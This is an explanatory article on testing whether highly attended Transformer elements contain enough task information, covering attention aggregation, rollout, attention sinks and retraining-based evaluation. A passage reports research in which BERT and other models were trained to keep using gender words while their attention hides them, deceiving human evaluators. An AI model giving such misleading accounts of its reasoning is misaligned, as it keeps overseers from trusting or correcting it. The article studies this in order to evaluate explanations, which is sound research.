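# Testing whether the elements a Transformer attends to still contain enough information to solve the task

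## Attention weights and the signal extracted from them

A Transformer is a neural network in which every position of a sequence can draw on every other position through a mechanism called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and researchers now use it for text, images and time series. The elements of its input are word pieces in a text, square patches in an image, or single time steps in a time series. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much one position draws on another.

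Many methods for explaining a Transformer's output start from its attention weights, which anyone with access to the trained model can read. These methods select the elements with the most attention and present them as the explanation. One way to check such a method is to train a second model from scratch on only those elements and see whether it can do the task. To understand this check, one needs to know where the weights come from, how they are reduced to a selection of elements, and which of two different claims about that selection the check tests.

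### Queries, keys and values

Inside the network each element is a vector, a list of numbers. An attention step multiplies that vector by three learned matrices and so produces three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical survey, glosses the query as the information a position is looking for, the key as the information a position has on offer, and the value as the content it hands over. Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries of all positions into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, and compute

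$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Multiplying Q and K takes the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Each dot product is divided by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in each key. Without this division, the dot products would tend to grow with d_k, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large ones leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each scaled dot product and divides by the total, so the resulting attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The output at each position is the average of all the values, weighted by these attention weights.

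Take the three-word input "plot feels dull", with vectors of four numbers, so that the square root of d_k is 2. Let the query of "plot" be (1, 1, 0, 2), and let the keys of the three words be (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1). The dot products are 2, 0 and 4, and halving them gives 1, 0 and 2. The exponentials are 2.72, 1.00 and 7.39, which total 11.11, and dividing by that total gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. If the values were the single numbers 2, 1 and −4, the output at "plot" would be about −2.1, mostly the contribution of "dull". With the queries (1, 1, 0, 0) for "feels" and (0, 0, 0, 2) for "dull", the same steps fill in the rest of the attention matrix:

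| Attention from | to "plot" | to "feels" | to "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plot" | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| "feels" | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| "dull" | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Each row of the attention matrix holds the attention that one position gives out, and always sums to 1. The sum of a column is the total attention that one element receives, which can vary. For example, it is 0.87 for "plot", 0.46 for "feels" and 1.67 for "dull".

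A working Transformer has many such matrices. It consists of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, and each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. An input of N elements yields one N × N matrix for each head of each layer (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025, *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*). The encoder of the 2017 model, the part that reads the input, has 6 layers of 8 heads and therefore 48 matrices. BERT, a language model used in much of the research on attention, has 144 heads (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). These N × N matrices change with every new input.

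### One score per element

Identifying which elements got the most attention requires reducing the Transformer's many attention matrices to one number per element, and there is no agreed way to do this.

The simplest methods ignore most of the attention weights. Many classifiers, including BERT, add an artificial element to the input, the classification token, and make their prediction from its final vector. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) uses only that token's row of attention weights in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the heads. When the model splits a word into pieces, the method adds up their weights.

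Other methods combine the attention matrices of all heads and layers. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, average the matrices and then sum each column, so that an element's score is the total attention it receives. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, combine the heads, then the layers, and then reduce the resulting matrix to one score per element, taking either the maximum or the sum at each stage. They leave out the average because it differs from the sum only by a constant factor. In the last step, a sum has to run down the columns, because summing along the rows of a softmax matrix gives every element the same score.

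The choice between maximum and sum can change which element ranks highest. Suppose the toy model has a second head, whose rows for "plot", "feels" and "dull" are (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.20, 0.40). Summing over both heads and down the columns gives 1.67 for "plot", 1.86 for "feels" and 2.47 for "dull". Taking the maximum over the same entries gives 0.42, 0.80 and 0.67. The sum ranks "dull" first, and that word is enough to determine the sentiment of the phrase. The maximum ranks "feels" first because of a single large entry, although that word doesn't indicate the sentiment.

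None of these recipes follows attention from one layer to the next. Above the first layer a position no longer holds just its own element but a mixture of several, so a weight on the position "feels" is partly a weight on whatever has already flowed into it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. They average the heads of each layer into one matrix W. They then allow for the residual connection, a bypass that adds each position's previous vector to the output of the attention step, by mixing in the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

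$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Finally, they multiply the matrices A of all layers, with later layers on the left. Each entry of the product is the sum, over all paths from an input element to a position in the top layer, of the product of the weights along each path.

The two toy matrices can also be treated as successive layers instead of parallel heads, with the second on top. The top layer's raw row for "plot" puts 0.80 on "feels" and 0.10 each on "plot" and "dull". Rollout gives 0.39 to "plot", 0.27 to "feels" and 0.34 to "dull". The weight on "plot" rises because rollout assigns half of each layer's weight to the position's own earlier content. Much of the weight on "feels" moves to "dull" because the "feels" position attends to "dull" in the lower layer.

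Abnar and Zuidema compared the resulting scores with a separate measure of each word's importance, the change in a model's output when they blanked out that word. The model predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In its last layer, the blanking scores had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow through them, reached 0.70. The advantage over raw attention may not carry over to other models. On a sentiment classifier, where they measured importance with gradients, all three correlations were below 0.15.

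Rollout is also an approximation, as Abnar and Zuidema warn. It uses only attention weights, leaving out the value vectors and the other computations in each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for the exact course of the network's internal states. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies the method to image patches, notes that a rollout score does not depend on which class the model favours. A high score marks a patch that contributes to the decision by rollout's measure, but does not show whether the patch counts for or against a class.

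### Thresholds and top-k rules

Scores rank the elements, and a further rule decides how many to keep. The extracted signal consists of the elements kept. The selection pattern, or mask, specifies which positions are kept or dropped, regardless of the elements in them.

A top-k rule keeps the k elements with the highest scores. Jain and colleagues also use a stricter version that keeps the unbroken run of k words with the highest total score. This run is easier to read but may include unimportant words between important ones. The choice of k is free, and *Learning to Explain* (2026), a study of word-level explanations, sets it to the average number of words that human annotators had marked as important: 3 for film-review sentences, 15 for sentences judged for grammaticality and 9 for posts labelled for hate speech. When a sentence has fewer than k elements, its procedure keeps the whole sentence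 without selecting anything.

A threshold keeps every element whose score exceeds some value, so the number kept varies from input to input. Schwenke and Atzmueller set theirs for each input as the average or maximum score divided by a constant, which a person must tune. They also use two thresholds at once. They keep time steps above the higher one unchanged, remove those below the lower one, and replace each run of steps in between with a single point at its centre, whose value is the median of the run. The summed toy scores average 2.00, so constants of 1 and 1.1 give thresholds of 2.00 and 1.82. With these thresholds, "dull" is kept, "feels" falls into the middle band and "plot" is removed.

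Extracting a signal from attention weights requires choosing which layers and heads to use, whether to take the maximum or the sum, and how many elements to keep. The original model, the trained Transformer whose attention is under study, does not determine any of these choices. A poor result may therefore come from the extraction method rather than from attention itself.

### Task information

Whether an extracted signal is any good for the task depends on what it reveals about the correct label. Information theory has a measure for this, mutual information. For an input X and a label Y it is

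$$I(X;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

The fraction compares how often an input and a label occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated, and the symbol in front of the bracket stands for the average over all cases. I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. Below, "the task information in X" means I(X;Y), and "the task information in the extracted signal X_S" means I(X_S;Y).

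Suppose half of all film reviews are positive. Before reading a review, a person has one bit of uncertainty about its label, as with a coin toss. If the full review always reveals the label, it carries one bit of task information. Suppose an extraction rule keeps only one word of each review, "dull" or "bright" equally often, and that word indicates the correct label nine times in ten. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the word carries about 0.53 bits, and a person who sees only the word can guess the label correctly at most 90% of the time. If the rule uses only the input, the extracted signal can't contain more task information than the whole input.

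Task information, as defined here, is information about the correct label, Y. In *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), an earlier and unrelated paper of the same name, Y is the output of the model being explained, which may differ from the correct label. That paper selects the elements with the highest mutual information with this output.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and two separate claims

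An explanation serves a different purpose from a summary of the useful data. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning, which may be worse than having no account. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

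Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and hold the explanation up against it. Researchers therefore measure faithfulness through proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. This makes it all the more necessary to be exact about what a given test measures. Two claims about an extracted signal need separate names:

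- **Claim A:** the kept elements contain enough information to solve the task.
- **Claim B:** the original model relied on the kept elements to reach its output.

Claim A is about the data, while Claim B is about the inner workings of one particular network. In the notation above, Claim A holds when I(X_S;Y) is close to I(X;Y). The original model matters to Claim A only because its attention picked the elements.

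The elements that contain enough information to solve the task may not be the ones the model's output depends on. Suppose a review contains the word "dull" in its first line and "two stars" in its last, and a model attends most to "dull" while its output depends entirely on the stars. Keeping "dull" preserves enough information to judge the review, but not the information the model used. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) makes the general point that a feature can be informative without the classifier using it. Conversely, a badly trained model may base its output on the reviewer's name, which has no bearing on the verdict. Somebody trying to repair that model would want an explanation that picks out the name, even though the name is no help in solving the task.

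Which claim matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction for another family of explanation methods and gives two examples. Loan applicants want to know why this model rejected them, so an explanation of what generally predicts default doesn't help them. Biologists who train a model on measurements use it only to find relationships in the data.

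Retraining a fresh model tests claim A. The fresh model learns only from the extracted signals and the correct labels, so if it predicts the labels of new inputs about as well as the original model did, the signals must hold most of the task information the original model could use. Schwenke and Atzmueller train a second model for this reason, to verify that the highly attended elements still contain enough information for the classification. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also retrains, but after deleting the top-ranked elements instead of keeping them, a procedure known as remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because the fresh model may have missed information that was there. In Chen and colleagues' formulation, a trained predictor gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. On claim B, Jain and colleagues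 say their extracted snippets are faithful explanations of the new classifier, which had no other text to use, but they do not claim this for the model whose attention chose the snippets.

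## Why highly attended elements may lack the task information

The design of a Transformer does not guarantee that an element with a high attention score holds task information, which is why claim A is tested by training a fresh model. Training adjusts the attention weights to make the final output correct, and a large weight can help with that without bringing in any useful content. Even when the content is useful, it may have come from a different element than the one that gets the score.

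### A large weight on a short vector

An attention head adds up vectors, so an element's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as on its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the contribution of an element x as αf(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the element's value vector after one further learned matrix. The size of the contribution is

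$$\lVert \alpha f(x)\rVert = \alpha\,\lVert f(x)\rVert$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose a head gives a full stop a weight of 0.7 and the word "dull" a weight of 0.2. If the full stop's vector has length 0.1 and that of "dull" has length 2, the contributions are 0.07 and 0.4. A heatmap of the weights ranks the full stop first, although "dull" contributes almost six times as much.

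Kobayashi and colleagues looked for this pattern in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input has a separator, an artificial marker, after each paragraph. The separator received very large weights but contributed little, and the rank correlation between its weight and its vector length was −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary words, so the cancelling is mostly confined to markers and punctuation. Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 over the whole vocabulary) but hardly larger weights (0.06, or 0.28 without markers and punctuation). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of words like "the" mainly by shortening their vectors, and selecting elements by weight misses most of this reduction.

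The separator is the clearest example for claim A. It is identical in every input, so keeping it can't help distinguish a positive review from a negative one. Scoring elements by the length of αf(x) would rank it lower, but even a long vector may contain nothing relevant to the label.

### Attention sinks

Heads put large weights on markers partly because of the softmax. It makes the weights in each row add up to 1, so a head has to place its attention somewhere even when nothing in the input is relevant. Researchers call an element that collects such attention an attention sink. In language models, it is usually the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention averaged over all layers and 83% in one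 layer.

A share of that size can make an extraction rule fail. Suppose every position of a 100-element input gives 46.7% of its attention to the first element. That element's column sums to 46.7, while the other 99 columns average 0.54. A threshold at half the maximum score would then keep the first element and probably nothing else. A top-k rule would lose only one of its k places to the first element, but that is a third of the selection when k is 3.

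Several explanations of sinks have in common that they do not depend on what the element means:

- In a model that reads from left to right, every later position can draw on the first one, while the first can draw on nothing but itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes it a natural place for surplus attention, whatever token stands there.
- *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are unusually short. Its keys still attract attention because they form small angles with the queries of later positions.
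- Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they keep the vectors of different positions from blending too much.
- Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, created sinks at positions of their own choosing. They did so by changing which positions could attend to which, or by amplifying the variance of one token's vector.

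Dropping the first token before ranking does not always remove the sink. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes, the sink moves around and often falls on white space or on the placeholders for missing words. In models that combine images and text, sinks also form on image patches that carry little information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which reviews that work, also cites a dissenting analysis in which the sink encodes global information about the input that shapes the model's output. Even then, the raw element at the sink's position would be a poor choice for the extracted signal, because it does not contain that information, which has to come from the other elements.

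### Content that has moved to another position

Above the first layer, the mixture at a position can hold content from many elements, but an extraction rule keeps only the element that originally stood there. In *InfoFlow*, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026) use a set to represent the positions whose information each position can hold. At the input, each position's set contains only itself. In the mode of attention they consider most efficient, each head in a layer adds the set of the position to which it gives the most weight. With the 12 heads per layer of the standard BERT model, a position could hold information from up to 13 elements after one layer and 169 after two, or fewer if several heads pick the same position. In trained two-layer Transformers, Yu and colleagues could recover the most attended element from the vector of the position that had attended to it, with an error as low as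 8% of the error before training.

Suppose the lower layers copy "dull" into the vector at the full stop, and the classification token in the last layer attends to the full stop. The rule then keeps the full stop, even though the model used the information from "dull".

In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues compared the vector at each position with the original vector of the same word. The similarity had dropped substantially by the middle layers. They also shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. A sensible-looking map is therefore weak evidence that positions still represent words.

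The original word may still be recoverable despite the drop in similarity. Yu and colleagues point out that the residual connection keeps each position's own element accessible. The mismatch may also vary with depth. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review by Mondal and Jagtap (2026), reports that Voita and colleagues studied models trained, like BERT, to fill in masked words, and found that information about each word's identity decreases in the early layers and increases again in the last ones.

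### Routes around attention

The residual connection also keeps an element present at its own position, however little weight it receives, and attention weights do not reflect this. After the attention step, a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. It can amplify a small contribution from one word or cancel a large one from another without changing that layer's attention weights.

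Even with these routes, an element cannot affect the output without receiving some attention. The classification token starts out the same for every input, so any information about the text in its final vector came through attention in some layer. But the attention weights do not accurately measure how much came from each element. Mondal and Jagtap write that attention rollout often fails on images because it ignores skip connections (another name for residual connections) and non-linear activations. The criticism about skip connections is too strong, because the identity matrix in rollout's formula represents them, though only with a fixed share.

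### One number in place of many

Combining heads and layers into one score per element loses further detail. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained BERT to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The classification token's attention to words that reveal gender was 13.9% on average over the heads, but the maximum was 99.7%. These words can therefore look moderately important or decisive, depending on how the heads are combined.

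Summing or averaging attention over heads treats every head equally, whether or not it affects the output. Kadem and Zheng describe an experiment in which Michel and colleagues removed BERT's heads one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance.

Another limit remains whichever aggregation method is used. Many explanation methods assume an additive model, in which each element contributes separately and the output depends on the total. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models*, proved that Transformers cannot represent such models. For example, an additive model must count "dull dull" twice as much as "dull", whereas an attention head without information about word order returns the same weighted average for both. Task information can also lie in a combination of elements. In "not dull", a rule that keeps only the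 higher-scoring word may keep "dull" and reverse the meaning.

### A case where experts marked the evidence

To see how far attention can miss the task information in practice, we need inputs in which someone has marked where the answer is. Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019) built such a dataset in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*. Doctors wrote more than 10,000 questions about whether a treatment had changed some outcome, and marked the passage in the trial report that gave the answer. The reports averaged about 4,200 words.

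The network was a GRU with an attention layer on top, rather than a Transformer. A GRU is a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates a running summary. Even after Lehman and colleagues first trained the attention layer on the marked passages, the evidence received less than 14% of the attention. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A network that received only the marked passages reached 0.74, so the text did contain the task information.

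Evidence can receive a small share of attention and still rank high, because 14% is a lot for a short passage in a long report. In the best version, a randomly chosen evidence word outranked a randomly chosen other word about 84% of the time. But the average evidence word still ranked behind about 16% of the other words, or nearly 700, so a rule that kept the top hundred could miss much of the evidence. The network was also weak, and a well-trained Transformer may miss less. A version that saw only the question scored 0.47, which suggests that the best version made little use of the reports.

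### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 several groups tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, a question closer to claim B than to claim A. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly featured BiLSTM text classifiers with a single attention layer. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector depends on the words around it before attention is computed. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) says these studies relied mainly on sensitivity analysis, such as changing the attention and observing the output.

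In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with the change in output after deleting a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average agreement between gradients and the attention weights of a BiLSTM, a type of recurrent network, ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, and was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews. With an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement on IMDb rose to about 0.65, which suggests that mixing between positions causes much of the disagreement.

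Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, and often found that the output barely changed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value, and found them for many texts. Changing the attention did change the output for patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where a few words determine the classification. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion are not the ground truth. They also acknowledge that a correlation over all words would hide any strong agreement among the top few, which are the words an extraction rule keeps.

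Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers with recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders or no encoder, and rescaled the remaining weights. In recurrent models that attended to sentences, they compared removing the highest weight with removing another weight chosen at random. Neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of test texts, depending on the dataset. They also removed weights in ranked order until the prediction changed. In 10 of 16 models with an encoder, ranking by gradients required fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. In models without an encoder, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. They did not test self-attention or multiple heads, so their results don't apply directly to Transformers.

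They themselves attribute the unchanged predictions to redundancy. A question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough. The most attended sentence could then fully satisfy claim A even though removing it doesn't change the prediction. The experiment is evidence that the sentence is not the sole cause of the prediction, but it doesn't measure how much task information the sentence contains.

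Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, independently of the network that computes them. They instead trained whole recurrent models (BiLSTMs) to match the original predictions while producing different attention. One matched the original F1 score on IMDb (0.906 against 0.902), though its attention diverged from the original by an average of 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. But the alternatives were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Some of the tasks were also poor tests, because making all the attention weights equal barely affected performance. On one news dataset, it lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960.

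Their most relevant experiment for claim A used the weights to guide a simpler model, which processes each word without its context and then combines the results using fixed weights:

| Weights that guide the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
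| From the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly gave the best of these F1 scores, except on anemia, where the adversarial weights did equally well. The original weights evidently carry some information about which words are useful for the task. But the simple model still received every word, including those with small weights, so the result does not show that the words with the largest weights are enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one, and that its value depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness.

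**Transformers: deceptive attention.** Pruthi and colleagues included BERT, which makes their result the most direct of the four for Transformers. They chose words that a model needs for high accuracy and added a penalty for attending to them during training:

$$R=-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^{T}m)$$

The vector m is 1 for each of these words and 0 for all others, so αᵀm is the total attention on these words. The penalty grows as that total approaches 1, and λ sets its strength. The table gives the results for BERT in percent, with λ = 0.1 and attention averaged over heads.

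| Task | Words to hide | Accuracy without these words | Ordinary training: accuracy / attention on them | With penalty: accuracy / attention on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician | Gender words | 95.0 | 97.2 / 13.9 | 97.2 / 0.01 |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Gender words | 72.8 | 100 / 80.8 | 99.9 / under 0.001 |
| Sentiment, with an unrelated sentence added | The review itself | 50.4 | 90.8 / 59.0 | 90.9 / under 0.01 |

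The second row is a counterexample to inferring claim A from a heatmap. Keeping only the words with the most attention would discard the pronouns, and BERT reached only 72.8% without them, even though the model whose attention selected the words is right 99.9% of the time.

Pruthi and colleagues found that smaller models used two of the mechanisms above to keep relying on pronouns that received little attention. A BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring positions, and still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases with the attention on pronouns set to zero. A model that did not mix information between positions lengthened the pronouns' vectors to offset their small weights. In a study with three participants, 66% of a BiLSTM's predictions appeared influenced by gender when participants saw the original attention, and none did when they saw the manipulated attention. Ordinary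 training lacks the penalty used to manipulate attention here, so these results show that attention can mislead, but not how often it does.

*ICE* (2026) tested attention-based explanations on seven language models by intervening on the input. It scores them by win rate and calls rates below 50% "anti-faithful". On IMDb the rate was 44% for GPT-2 and 95% for a Qwen model, so a good result for one model does not carry over to another. The anti-faithful cases were mostly gradient-based explanations, some of which ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. This weakens the older arguments that used gradients as the standard for judging attention. *ICE* also found no correlation between these scores and agreement with human annotations for three models on a dataset of sentence pairs.

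None of the experiments in this dispute trained a model on the attended words alone. They changed the weights, deleted words or guided a model that still received the whole text. A heatmap can't show whether the most attended elements contain enough information to solve the task, so claim A needs its own test.

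## How the retraining test works

The retraining test of claim A works with any method that scores elements, and several of the studies below applied it to gradients or other scores instead of attention. Much of the difficulty is in interpreting the result, because an accuracy of 88% means little without knowing how accurate a model could be with other elements or with none.

### The procedure

1. Train the original model on the full inputs and their correct labels, then leave it unchanged.
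2. Run every training, validation and test input through it, and reduce the attention weights to one score per element.
3. Fix a selection size, such as 10% of the elements, and select the highest-scoring elements of each input.
4. Build reduced copies of all three datasets. Each input keeps its correct label and its selected elements. Delete the other elements, or replace them with a fixed value.
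5. Train a fresh model on the reduced training set, use the reduced validation set to decide when to stop, and measure accuracy on the reduced test set. Repeat this with several random seeds.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for other selection sizes, and compare the accuracies with each other and with a set of controls.

Step 2 covers the training inputs because the fresh model is both trained and tested on reduced inputs. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, count scoring these inputs as one of two large computational burdens, since a check without retraining needs scores only for all or part of the test set. Attention weights add little to this burden because the model computes them in every pass. The other burden is the training itself. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* covers 18 scoring methods on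 three image datasets, at five selection sizes and with the top-ranked pixels either kept or removed. That makes 540 reduced datasets and, with five networks trained on each, 2,700 training runs.

Step 5 repeats the training because the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples, can change the result a great deal. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, trained a recurrent network five times on the full text of a synthetic question-answering task. Its average accuracy was 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 77%, so a single run on this task could make almost any selection of elements look good or bad. On film reviews, the interval was about one point wide.

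A fresh model can start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Madsen and colleagues also used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and for each reduced dataset they started again from the general-purpose pretrained network and fine-tuned it. Such a model counts as fresh because it has not been trained on the task's labels, though it has already learned a good deal about language from pretraining.

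Step 4 does not specify what should replace a dropped element. The image benchmark fills dropped pixels with the average colour. Madsen and colleagues replace each dropped word with a mask token, which preserves the length of the text. The mask tokens also reveal the original positions of the kept words, and this pattern may itself reveal the label. Deleting the dropped words would hide those positions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) includes the reference value for an absent feature among the choices that a study should report.

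Some studies use one ranking for the whole dataset instead of one per input. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which uses tabular data, averages the scores over all training rows, replaces the values in the top-ranked columns with the column averages, and retrains the model. A shared ranking makes sense when a column always means the same thing, such as a person's age, but makes little sense for text, where the fifth word of one review is unrelated to the fifth word of the next.

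### Keep-and-retrain and remove-and-retrain

The six steps describe keep-and-retrain, which some papers abbreviate to KAR or KEAR. Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, differs only in which elements it drops.

| | Keep-and-retrain | Remove-and-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh model receives | Only the highest-scoring elements | Everything except the highest-scoring elements |
| Accuracy if the top elements hold the task information | Stays near the full-input level | Falls, unless other elements hold the same information |
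| Better ranking, at a given size | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |

Keep-and-retrain tests claim A directly, since the fresh model receives the elements the claim is about. The two procedures can produce identical datasets, because removing the top 30% of elements leaves the same inputs as keeping the bottom 70%. Papers that report keep-and-retrain often state the share removed, so "90% removed" in those papers means the top 10% remain.

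In *NormLime*, Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020) used keep-and-retrain on images of handwritten digits, with their own scoring method, which does not involve attention. Networks retrained without the lowest-ranked half of the pixels were as accurate as the original, at about 99%. Dropping the lowest-ranked 30% of the convolutional layers' output features, instead of pixels, raised accuracy from 99.06% to 99.31%. Dropping features cannot add task information, so the gain presumably came from an easier learning problem.

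### Why the test needs a fresh model

Feeding the reduced inputs to the original model would be much cheaper. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence, define two scores of this kind. Let *m* be the original model, *x* the full input, *r* the selected words and *j* the class that the model predicts for *x*:

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

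$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

Here m(x)_j is the probability the model assigns to class *j* for input x, and x∖r is the input without the selected words. Sufficiency is the drop in this probability when the input is reduced to the selected words, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected words are removed, so a high value is good. Suppose a model assigns "negative" a probability of 0.95 for a whole review, 0.60 for the selected words alone and 0.90 for the rest. Sufficiency is then 0.35 and comprehensiveness is 0.05, and both scores are poor. To cover several selection sizes, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

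Both scores are based on the model's own prediction, whether or not it is correct. A selection that preserves a wrong answer gets a good sufficiency score, even if it contains no information about the correct label.

A more serious problem is distribution shift. A model trained on whole reviews has never processed three isolated words or a page of mask markers. If it fails on them, the task information may be missing, or the input may be too different from the training data. The image benchmark separates these causes with an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image network scored 76.68% on intact photographs and 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. Networks trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 lost points, so most of the drop came from distribution shift rather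 than missing information.

The same paper includes a small artificial example in which the right ranking is known. Each input has 16 numbers, only four of which carry information about the label, and the example deliberately ranks the 12 useless numbers highest. Without retraining, removing the top-ranked numbers soon reduces accuracy, so the worst possible ranking looks like a good one. If the model is retrained, accuracy holds until all 12 useless numbers (75% of the input) are gone and the informative ones start to be removed.

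Distribution shift makes some published sufficiency scores hard to interpret. DeYoung and colleagues tested a network that combines BERT with a recurrent layer and an attention layer. On film reviews, its most attended words had a sufficiency of 0.097, compared with 0.330 for random words. On pairs of short sentences, the order was reversed, and the most attended words scored 0.583 and random words 0.487. These inputs average 16 words, so several of the selections contain only a word or two. The attended words may have lacked the evidence, or the network may have processed such short fragments abnormally. Random fragments are just as short, so they share part of this problem, but not necessarily all of it.

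Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry about unfamiliar inputs but find the usual argument for it incomplete. They write that for a given trained model, the cause of a drop is unambiguous, because the output changed when the words were replaced. They object instead that the model was never trained on how to treat such inputs, so its output depends on arbitrary factors such as the random seed. Their example is a BERT model that has learned the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the word leaves only the mask marker, which never occurred in the training data. The model still returns a probability, but the data did little to determine it.

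A model's unfamiliarity with fragments can also make a selection look better than it is. Hase and colleagues took BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, drew many random subsets of the words and kept the subset with the best (lowest) sufficiency score. The average score was −1.5 percentage points, meaning the models were slightly more confident about these fragments than about the full sentences. For models that had also trained on randomly reduced inputs, the same search got no lower than 15.4 points. Part of the first result therefore came from the models' unfamiliarity with fragments, which a search for good scores can exploit.

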